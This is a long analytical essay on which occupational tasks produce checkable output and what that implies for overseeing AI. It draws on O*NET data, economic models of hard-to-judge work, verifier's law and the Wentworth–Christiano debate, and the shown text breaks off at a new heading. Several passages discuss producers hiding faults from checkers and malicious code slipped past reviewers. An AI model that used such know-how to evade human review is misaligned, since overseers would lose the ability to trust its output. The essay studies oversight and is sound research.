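# Which occupations produce work that can be checked, and what that means for overseeing AI

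## Occupations as bundles of tasks, and what it means to check an output

Checkability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone other than the producer can tell whether a piece of work is good. It varies widely between tasks. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that a column of figures adds up, while a hospital that reorganises its wards may need years to learn whether the new arrangement is better. Checkability has become important because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code, reports and advice in very large quantities, and overseeing them mostly means having a person or another machine judge whether the result is right. A check that takes a minute is little burden, but people will be tempted to skip one that takes an expert a week.

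Occupations don't sort neatly into checkable and uncheckable ones, because the tasks within a single occupation can differ in how easily their outputs can be checked. In one year, an accountant might reconcile a ledger, prepare a tax return, value a stake in a private company whose shares nobody trades, and advise a client on whether to merge with a competitor.

Reconciling a ledger means matching a firm's record of its payments against someone else's, usually the bank's, and accounting for every difference. A colleague or software can check within minutes whether the two agree. A fraudulent payment will appear in both records, so agreement isn't perfect proof, but this check is about as good as any in office work. Only part of a tax return is as easy to check. It is easy to confirm that the sums add up and that the income matches the employer's forms. Whether the spare bedroom counts as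 an office is a question of law and fact, and the client may only learn the answer if the tax authority examines the return, which it never does for most returns.

The private stake has no market price to compare with the accountant's number. A second accountant can redo the work and get a different figure, and both figures may be defensible. If the owner sells the stake five years later, the sale will provide a price, but the company will have changed by then. Merger advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened if the client had decided the other way.

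So "can anyone check an accountant's work?" has at least four answers, and the sensible thing is to ask task by task.

### Tasks, and the database that lists them

Labour economists faced a similar difficulty earlier, when studying automation. Technology has transformed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers without eliminating either occupation, so economists began studying the tasks within a job, according to the research group Epoch AI's review of attempts to predict automation. The economist David Autor defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy.

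Estimates of automation risk can differ greatly depending on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual tasks. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne started from ratings of whole occupations and put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at individual tasks and got 9% for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The two figures cover different countries, but Epoch AI notes that task-level studies typically found a much smaller share at high risk. The choice also matters for checking, because someone who rates a whole job has to give a single rating to tasks that may differ in how easily their outputs can be checked.

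Most research on AI and work takes its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work, and 16 of those used it. The August 2026 release contains 18,838 task statements, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. Each statement is a single sentence, such as "Review accounts for discrepancies and reconcile differences." The accountants' profile on O*NET OnLine has 30 of them, including statements on reconciling accounts and on tax returns. Valuation appears mainly as knowledge the accountant needs to work out a taxpayer's liability. Merger advice is missing, and the nearest entry is a general one about analysing a business to make projections or give advice. This is only one occupation, but a researcher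 who scored accountants from that list would barely cover the work that is hardest to check.

The ratings come mostly from people who do the work. O*NET samples workplaces, then workers within them. Where workers are hard to find, it recruits experts instead, who must have five years' experience in the occupation as a worker, trainer or supervisor. It aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation and considers stopping once it is sure of getting 15. That is a small sample for an occupation like accountants and auditors, which had about 1.3 million workers in the United States in 2021, according to the Voorhees Center's *Accountants and Auditors*.

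O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines three ratings that respondents supply for a task. Relevance is the share of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Frequency is how often respondents do the task. A task is "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more. All other tasks are "supplemental". The website also converts importance to a scale of 0 to 100, so a 3 becomes a 50.

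For accountants, the Voorhees Center took the five top tasks from a 2022 release, and all five scored 90 or above. The highest, at 92, was preparing detailed reports on audit findings. The others were also audit work of one kind or another: looking for fraud and weak controls, inspecting the books, supervising audits, reporting the results to management. In other words, the tasks that accountants and auditors rate as most important largely consist of checking other people's work. (Who checks the audit is a fair question, and not an easy one.)

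A known weakness of O*NET is that some of its data are old. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, mined 155 million job advertisements partly because the surveys behind O*NET change slowly and were never meant for tracking work over time. The August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 of the 911 occupations that have them, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). A more basic limit for checkability is that none of the three ratings covers how anyone would know that a task had been done well, so researchers who want that information have to add it themselves.

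To get from tasks to an occupation, they usually score each task and take a weighted average:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is a task's score and w is its weight, often the importance rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accountant's four tasks score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for checkability, and that their importance ratings are 4, 4, 3 and 3. The occupation then scores 7.6/14, or about 0.54. An occupation in which every task scored 0.54 would get the same overall score but need quite different oversight.

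Putka and colleagues point out that simple averages can also miss how tasks depend on one another, which may make a job more than the sum of its parts. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, a lecture on automation, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that somebody has to perform, and argue that it matters which tasks a machine takes over, as well as how many. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and wages stall or fall. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining work is more specialised and pays better. Employment of taxi drivers rose by 209% between 2000 and 2018, while their relative wages fell by 5%. Employment of proofreaders fell by 43% over the same years, and their relative wages were 15% higher in 2018 than in 1980.

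Something similar probably happens with checking. If software takes over the accountant's reconciliations, the invented score for the remaining work drops from 0.54 to 0.40, because the accountant now spends the whole day on tasks that were already harder to check.

Putka and colleagues were mostly reviewing measures of AI exposure, which score how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In one widely used version, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if a language model, in some cases with extra software built around it, would cut the time it takes by at least half. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses, although Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually treat it as one. It also doesn't measure how easily the output can be checked. A model might draft the merger advice and reconcile the ledger equally fast, so both tasks would count as fully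 exposed, even though a clerk could confirm the ledger within hours and no one could fully confirm the advice. This gap seems likely to remain, because none of the 16 new indices that Putka and colleagues propose for O*NET, which cover knowledge, skills, tasks and whole jobs, deals with how hard it is to judge the result.

### What a check can look at

A check can examine the output, the process that made it, or the outcome, meaning what happened later. The accountants' task list on O*NET OnLine has examples of each. Examining the inventory to verify ledger entries checks the output. Evaluating a firm's financial systems and recommending controls checks the process. For example, an auditor might ask whether the same person approves and makes payments. Reporting how actual costs compare with budgeted costs checks the outcome.

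To check an output, a reviewer needs something to compare it with, and for the stake in the private company there is little. The reviewer can check the process instead, by asking whether the accountant used an accepted method, picked sensible companies for comparison, and wrote down the assumptions. This catches sloppiness and some dishonesty. But a careful process can still produce a wrong number, and a reviewer who shares the accountant's mistaken view of the industry will approve it.

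Outcomes are hard to use as a test of work because they can take years to appear and depend partly on luck. A budget can be compared with actual spending and income within the year, but a merger may take ten years to judge. Good advice to merge can come just before a recession, and bad advice just before a boom, so it takes many similar decisions for the luck to average out. A bank that makes thousands of small loans has enough decisions to judge this way, but a family firm that merges once does not.

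Much of the time, clients don't check the work at all. They hire a certified public accountant because of the licence, or a firm because a neighbour liked it. This is often reasonable, but it isn't checking, because a licence or a recommendation doesn't show whether a particular piece of work is correct. It also relies on earlier checks by other people, such as the examiners who marked the accountant's papers and the past clients who had some reason to be pleased. If those people couldn't tell good work from bad, reputation is a much weaker guide. For example, a merger adviser's long list of happy clients may mostly show that the adviser is good at dealing with clients.

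### Paying for work that the buyer cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated goods that a buyer can judge before purchase, such as a dress, from those a buyer can judge only by using them, such as tinned tuna. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added qualities that the buyer can't judge even after use, which they called credence qualities. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so can't tell from experience whether the operation was necessary.

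"Never" is a little too strong, since the patient could pay a pathologist to examine the tissue. Darby and Karni meant that ordinary use reveals nothing and further information is expensive, so most buyers go without it. They were particularly interested in sellers who both diagnose the problem and sell the cure, such as surgeons and car mechanics, because these sellers can profit from recommending more than the buyer needs. A merger adviser who earns a fee only if the deal goes through is in the same position.

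Of the accountant's four tasks, the reconciliation is most like the dress, because the client can inspect it before accepting it. The merger advice has nearly all credence qualities. The tax return has a mix of search, experience and credence qualities. Such mixes are common, so it is usually more accurate to speak of credence qualities than of credence goods.

Now suppose an employer knows all this and wants to pay for good work anyway. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what goes wrong in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure results on some of them better than on others. Take an accounting firm that can count reconciled ledgers but can't measure how carefully its staff value private companies. The obvious move is to pay a bonus per ledger. In the two-task version of the model, where one task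 can't be measured at all, the best bonus rate is

b = (B₁ − d·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·k)

B₁ is the value to the firm of a little more effort on ledgers, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on valuations. d is how much valuation effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of ledger effort. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, σ² is the noise in the ledger count, and k is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises.

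If ledger effort is worth 10, valuation effort is worth 8, and every extra hour on ledgers takes half an hour away from valuations, the top of the fraction is 6, and the bonus should be well below what the ledgers alone would justify. If valuation effort is worth 25, the top is negative, and the firm does best to pay no ledger bonus at all. A flat salary is therefore sometimes the right response to work that nobody can measure. This assumes that staff will put some care into valuations without a reward for it. If they won't, a flat salary won't change that. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs, so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest on salary. Which tasks are bundled into an occupation may therefore depend partly on what an employer can check.

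The displacement part of this argument also applies to AI models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the attempts that score well, so the developer too rewards the part of the work that somebody has found a way to score.

For most of history, the time it took to produce work limited how much of it anyone had to check. Suppose a merger memo takes 40 hours to write and 8 hours for a partner to review. Review is a sixth of the total, and few people would consider it the bottleneck. If an AI system cuts the writing to one hour, review becomes eight-ninths of the total. If the firm also orders ten memos where it used to order one, the partner must spend 80 hours reviewing them or start to skim. This matters much less for the reconciled ledger, because software can check it about as fast as it produces it. AI reduces the time needed to produce both the memo and the ledger, but the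 time needed to check the memo may not fall with it.

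## What makes an output cheap or costly to check

*LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) calls a check cheap if it takes less work than solving the problem. By that standard, the merger memo becomes costly to check once an AI system writes it in an hour, even though the partner's review still takes 8 hours. The review takes that long for several reasons, and any one of them can apply to an output without the others.

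### Where the cost comes from

Some outputs are hard to check because nobody has settled what a good one would be. A bakery's owner may love the designer's new logo while the customers find it dull, and examining the logo more closely won't show who is right. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI systems, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. A task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, as with the logo, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to confirm that anyone has reached it.

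Checking some outputs requires information that isn't in them. An engineer can check a drawing of a bracket from the drawing alone, but someone reviewing a social worker's decision to leave a child at home needs the family's history and perhaps a visit to the house.

Feedback can take a long time. A forester who chooses a tree species for a hillside may retire before anyone knows whether it suited the soil. Waiting takes no labour, but the forester will have planted several more hillsides before the result is known.

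Hiring an expert to check an output costs money. A publisher who reads no Finnish, for example, has to hire someone who does to check a translation into Finnish. Finding that person is fairly easy, but very few people can check a safety calculation for a nuclear reactor, and most of them are busy.

Hiring an expert to check work helps less if experts disagree, or if the same expert would give a different answer next week. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein say the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were very inconsistent. A second opinion from one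 of these clinicians would therefore be a weak check on the first.

Outcomes can also be noisy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that results almost always involve some luck, especially in small samples. If fund managers had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 in every 1,000 would still beat it five years running. Their clients would probably mistake that luck for skill.

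A hiring decision is hard to check because the manager learns how the new employee performs but never how the rejected applicants would have done. If the employee is adequate, the choice looks fine, even if one of the rejected applicants would have been far better.

Finally, a checker may be unable to see what is missing from an output. When a lawyer searches a client's emails for documents that bear on a lawsuit, a colleague can quickly confirm that each document the lawyer selected is relevant. To find a relevant document that the lawyer missed, the colleague has to search the emails again.

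Some of these obstacles can be avoided. A soil scientist may be able to tell the forester today much of what the next 40 years would show. A company that hires thousands of people could hire a few applicants at random and compare them with its other hires, though few managers would want to justify doing so.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, may require searching hundreds of websites, but checking whether a proposed answer fits is often quick. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one.

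Wei also gives cases where checking takes longer than producing. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Language models make these cases more common because they can produce essays and hypotheses in any quantity.

Preparation can make later checks cheap. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem. With good test cases, nobody needs to read a student's code line by line. If the preparation takes F hours and each check then takes v hours, the average cost over n checks is

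F/n + v

If a set of tests takes 40 hours to write and a minute to run, a single check takes just over 40 hours in total, but a thousand checks average about three and a half minutes each. Preparation therefore saves time when many outputs answer the same question. The merger memo answers a question that nobody will ask again, so preparation would not save time there. Some questions are also hard to prepare for. In Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but an obscure name would still take some work to check.

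Someone also has to decide what to test. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system, and concludes that correctness is ultimately subjective. His conclusion is about right for an app but too strong for payroll, where the law sets most of the rules.

Producers can do some of the preparation for checking. Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, argues that developers should design AI products so that users can easily verify the output, because otherwise they may have to redo the work. For example, a tax return that links each figure to the form it came from is much quicker to check than a bare list of figures.

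Wei's "verifier's law" connects all this to training. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks ease of verification into five criteria:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Fast:** a check takes seconds.
- **Scalable:** many checks can run at once.
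- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, rather than only pass or fail them.

The reasoning is that reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts with a clear signal from each. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons is one problem that meets all five criteria. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them, worked on problems of this type. As further evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four criteria. This evidence is limited because researchers pick benchmarks partly for being easy to score, so success on them can't show how AI would have done on work that nobody knew how to score.

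In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy gives a shorter list of criteria. An AI system can practise a task if the environment is resettable (it can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). He contrasts AI, which automates what people can verify, with older software, which automated what they could specify. Resetting is a useful addition to Wei's criteria because some work has a clear result but can't be repeated. A barrister, for example, may get a clear verdict but can't run the same trial again with a different closing speech.

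Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maths, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure viewing time perfectly, but more of it isn't obviously good for the viewer. Training only requires a measurable result, so a task can be "verifiable" in this sense even if nobody has checked whether the result is good.

Keles objects to the law itself. A proposed set of prime factors is easy to check by multiplying them together, but this doesn't show how wrong an incorrect set is. A model that fails therefore has little to learn from, and Keles concludes that a task must allow verifiable progress. Wei partly anticipates this objection in the fifth criterion, and suggests averaging the results over many examples when a check can only pass or fail an answer. But if every attempt fails, the average stays at zero.

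In *What's Easy Now?* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, expects websites to be harder for AI coding agents in the long run than system software, such as the part of a database that stores the records. People have to judge whether a website is easy to use, and their feedback is slow and inconsistent. Tools can test the storage software against a fairly simple specification without human feedback. Wei, however, uses a website as an example of something any layperson can check quickly. Brooker and Wei seem to have different faults in mind. A layperson will notice at once that the photos don't load, but not that the site leaks passwords or would confuse a newcomer.

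Both lists describe what a developer needs to train a model, and the RL Feasibility Index applies similar ideas to occupations. An employer who only wants to check the work needs less. If a clerk takes three hours to check a monthly payroll run, the check is far too slow to pass Wei's test of speed, but the employer can spare three hours a month.

### Expensive checks and impossible ones

Work can be hard to check because a check is expensive or because no check exists. A trial of the bison diet would be expensive, but a government could pay for one. Nobody could find out what would have happened if the client had turned down the merger, however much they spent. A developer can buy a limited number of expensive checks and train a model on the results, so AI will probably learn to do work that is expensive to check sooner than work that nobody can check.

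Some outputs become easier to check over time. Nobody can score a strategy memo's predictions on the day it arrives, but six months later some of them will have come true or failed.

Sometimes, though, waiting for the outcome is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". It discusses alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Suppose a research team concludes that a powerful AI system would never abuse control of the electricity grid. Handing over the grid would be an easy way to find out whether this is true, but nobody should want to check it that way.

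More money also does little where reviewers share a blind spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses "fuzzy" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers reduces random mistakes, but not the mistakes they are all prone to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries most about conceptual work, such as philosophy and futurism, where people must rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith thinks humanity's record there is much weaker than in ordinary science, which is in turn harder to evaluate than work that aims to make a number go up.

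Whether a task looks checkable also depends on how good the attempts are. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same task, reproducing a piece of research, to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models came nowhere near a working result, which left nothing to score, so at the time the task would have seemed impossible to check. (A driving examiner has the same trouble with a candidate who can't start the car.)

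### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many hopes for overseeing AI rest on the idea that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Part of the idea's appeal comes from computer science. NP is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most experts believe that some of these problems have no quick method for finding one.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that NP problems show very little about whether checking is generally easier than generating. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the existence of NP is not evidence of how common such problems are. His counterexample is that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program stops.

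Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that most people learn from everyday life that checking work is easier than producing it. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A buyer who can't tell whether the program stops can send it back and ask for another.

Some arithmetic shows why sending work back is a good reply, and where it might fail. Suppose a contractor's attempt is good with probability p, costs g to produce and costs c to check. If the checker never makes a mistake, a good result costs on average

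(g + c) / p

With p = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 2, that is 6, so delegating beats doing the job oneself at a cost of 10. Now suppose the checker passes a fraction m of the bad attempts. The share of accepted work that is bad becomes

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If m is 0.2, 17% of the accepted work is bad. If the contractor hides faults well and m rises to 0.9, 47% of it is bad, and the buyer won't know which pieces are.

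Wentworth's response is mostly about m. A checker has to handle whatever arrives, including work meant to fool the checker. Reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. Wentworth says almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fraud.

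Christiano also argued that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, even if it was very hard to find. One AI system could therefore look for holes in another's code and show them to a person. Another participant objected that this never establishes what people want to know, which is that no flaws remain. Wentworth added that some flaws are hard to confirm even after someone points them out, and that people wouldn't notice these cases. He cited the unreliability of juries. Christiano replied that one can look for milder cases, which take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. This is evidence only about tricks that human programmers invented.

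Other commenters thought the stopping-program example was unfair because the producer supplies no proof that the program stops. Anyone can multiply two large primes and know that the result has exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the result would have to factor it to find out. If the producer also supplies the two primes, a computer can check the claim almost instantly. This suggests that a buyer should ask for evidence along with the output, at least where such evidence exists.

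### Refrigerators, surveyors and software

Wentworth extended the argument to markets in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth believes that deep research into a random household object, such as the refrigerator or the carpet, would usually reveal flaws that the owner had never noticed but would have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to do better. Wentworth expects the same when people delegate work to experts or AI, because the person delegating often doesn't know what matters. On Wentworth's reading, Christiano regards such goods as exceptions and thinks delegation mostly works.

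One commenter replied that anyone could find ways to improve any product with enough research, but a buyer has little time and wants something that makes life better. In learning more about popular products, the commenter had mostly found clever features that a buyer would never have invented. Wentworth agrees that the claim about household goods can be tested but says that doing so would take a lot of effort, so both sides are arguing largely from their own impressions. Even if Wentworth is right about the refrigerator, it is still far better than one the buyer could build. Christiano's argument depends only on that comparison, while Wentworth is asking whether the faults that buyers miss are serious.

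The evidence on hired experts favours Wentworth somewhat more. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was good, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. A client who hires by reputation may therefore be relying on a mistaken consensus.

A building survey contains both kinds of claim. If the surveyor reports damp in the north wall, the buyer can confirm it in minutes with a moisture meter, as Christiano would expect. If the surveyor reports no serious defects, the buyer can confirm that only by paying for another survey, and the second surveyor can't see behind the plaster either. Most buyers hope for the clean report, which is harder to check. The seller may also be an adversary who has painted over a stain to hide it.

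Software is similar in some ways. Wentworth imagines outsourcing part of an app and receiving a large chunk of code. Tools can prove that code meets a specification, but Wentworth says that writing a precise specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. Christiano points out that a security hole is easier to check, because anyone who claims to have found one can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The buyer can also copy software, run it a million times and invite strangers to break it, but can't take down the house's walls to look for rot. So repeated testing can push m much lower for software than for the survey, though never to zero.

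### When an expert's judgement is a good check

If there is no test to run, checking an output may depend on an experienced person's judgment. In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) argued that experts' performance depends on the task as well as the expert. Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

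Several of the people on the good list judge static things, such as soil and grain, while most of those on the poor list have to predict what people will do. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data, such as what customers owe, and much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. This is another reason to rate tasks instead of occupations.

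Kahneman, known for exposing bad intuitions, and Klein, known for studying good ones, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough chance to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, and the experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

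People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected the patients and made the hunches come true.

These conditions apply to the reviewer as well as the person who did the work. A partner who has reviewed merger memos for 30 years has seen how the mergers went but never how the alternatives would have gone, so the partner may have learned less from those years than it seems. The partner's confidence doesn't help, since Kahneman and Klein find that confidence is a poor indication of accuracy.

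Where the environment is regular, people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, as Christiano would predict. Most people can't think of the word that links "dive", "light" and "rocket", but they accept "sky" when they hear it. Weaker chess players can see the point of a champion's move when someone explains it.

But people often skip even a trivial check. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Checking takes a few seconds, but about half the students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% of students at somewhat less selective ones.

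### Six outputs compared

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Cause of checking cost | Payroll run | Formal proof | Five-day hurricane forecast | Commercial contract | Diagnosis | Strategy memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer? | Yes, under the pay rules | Yes | Yes, once the storm has moved | Partly | Usually | No |
| Self-contained? | Nearly; needs timesheets | Yes | Yes | Partly; needs the deal's background | No; needs the patient | No; needs the firm and its market |
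| Feedback delay | Days | Seconds to hours | Five days | Years, or never | Minutes to years | Years |
| Expertise needed | Clerk | Little for the proof, much for the theorem | Little after the storm, much before | Lawyer | Doctor | Senior people in the industry |
| Do experts agree? | Almost always | Yes | Often | More on wording than on risk | Depends on the illness | Rarely |
| Noise in the outcome | Very low | None | Moderate | High | Moderate | Very high |
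| Alternative observable? | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | No | Rarely | No |
| Omissions visible? | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Often not | No |

Averaging a column would be misleading, because one bad row can be enough to make a check expensive or useless. Even payroll has errors that complaints may not reveal. Underpaid employees will complain within days, but overpaid ones may keep quiet, and when the firm pays an employee who doesn't exist, there is no employee to complain.

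A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. Keles points out that the computer can't check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the theorem's statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

A hurricane forecast and a strategy memo are both about the future, but the forecast is far easier to check. Everyone can see within five days where the storm went, and the forecast didn't affect its path. One storm is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since a 30% chance of landfall is compatible with either result, but forecasts can be checked over many storms. A firm that follows a memo's advice to leave a market never learns how it would have done by staying.

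Diagnoses vary too much in how easily they can be checked to fit well in a single column. An X-ray will confirm or rule out most suspected broken arms within an hour. But a doctor who tells a patient that a headache is nothing serious may never find out if that was wrong, because a patient who gets worse may go to a different doctor.

A second lawyer can read every clause of a contract and still not notice that one is missing. Most contracts never end in a dispute, so most bad drafting does no harm, and the lawyer responsible has no reason to draft differently.

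## How researchers score occupations, and how far the scores can be trusted

O*NET lists more than 18,000 tasks, and few research teams can pay experts to read them all, so most researchers now use language models to rate them. They write a rubric, give it to a model with each task statement, and average the scores for each occupation. Nearly all the measures below use this method. They differ mainly in what the rubric covers, and only one directly scores how much effort checking takes.

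### Whether developers could train AI to do the task

The RL Feasibility Index estimates how easily developers could use reinforcement learning to teach a model each task. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built it from 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations. They had a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score each task, and they included the job title because the same words can describe very different work. For example, "prepare reports" mostly means formatting tables of numbers for a statistical assistant, but drawing together non-numerical evidence for a chief sustainability officer.

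The model first decided whether each task needs a physical body. Tasks that do, 43.9% of the total, scored zero and went no further, since the index covers only training that happens in software. The other tasks got a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, several of which resemble Wei's criteria:

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
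| Simulability | The setting is digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task is much the same | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes one step, not a long chain of decisions | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The model can work through text or code, without clicking through menus | 6.6 |
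| Tangibility | The work leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

A task's score on the index is

(mean of the eight scores − 1) / 9 × 100

so all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. Occupation scores are the usual importance-weighted averages, although the weights hardly matter here. Weighted and unweighted occupation scores have a correlation of 0.9995, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no such relationship.

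Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Tax preparers score 70.9. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners. Scores rise with pay, from an average of 34.2 in the lowest-paid decile of jobs to 42.7 in the eighth, then fall slightly. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't present these results as a forecast of job losses. Building a training environment costs money, and a developer may not build one for work that is rare or badly paid.

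Verification is one of eight equally weighted dimensions, so a task can score well on the index despite being hard to verify. Suppose one task scores 9, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, in the order of the table, and another scores 2, 9, 9, 8, 9, 8, 9 and 10. Both average 8, which gives each an index score of 77.8, above the average for data entry keyers. Yet the second task's verification score of 2 is near the bottom of the scale, which the rubric reserves for work that only rare experts can judge and on which they disagree.

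Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no easier to train on than one that is perfectly simulable but impossible to verify. This is true, but it seems a better argument for taking the lowest score than for averaging. An average lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, but easy simulation doesn't make up for having no way to tell good work from bad.

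In practice, few tasks are likely to be as lopsided as the second one, because the eight dimensions mostly rise and fall together. One common factor accounts for 69% of the variation between tasks. An occupation near the top of the index therefore probably produces work that is easy to verify.

The index is a poorer guide further down the ranking. The rubric gives the outcome of psychotherapy as an example of something professionals contest, yet mental health counsellors and family therapists score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. This is probably because the median is low, since many occupations consist largely of physical tasks that score zero.

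Scores of zero understate how easily some work can be checked. Dishwashers and stonemasons score zero because developers can't train software to do their work, but anyone can see whether a plate is clean, and a builder can hold a level against a stonemason's wall.

The index is also less similar to older measures than it looks. One of Eloundou's exposure scores gives full marks to tasks that a language model can speed up by itself and half marks to tasks that need extra software. The index's correlation with this score is 0.912, but much of that is because both give low scores to physical work. Among tasks that pass the physical test, the correlation falls to 0.379. If tasks that need extra software also get full marks, the same restriction lowers the correlation from 0.888 to 0.005. With scores from human raters instead of a model, it falls from 0.854 to −0.102.

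So for office work the two kinds of score are only loosely related, if at all. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink believe they may capture different features of work, although a noisy measure would also produce low correlations. The particular disagreements make some sense. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators score low on exposure, because little of their work is text, but high on the index, because instruments show immediately whether an action worked. For digital tasks, editors, writers and physicists score high on exposure, because a language model can save them time, but low on the index, because their output is hard to verify or their working conditions are hard to simulate.

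### Whether the worker produces or judges

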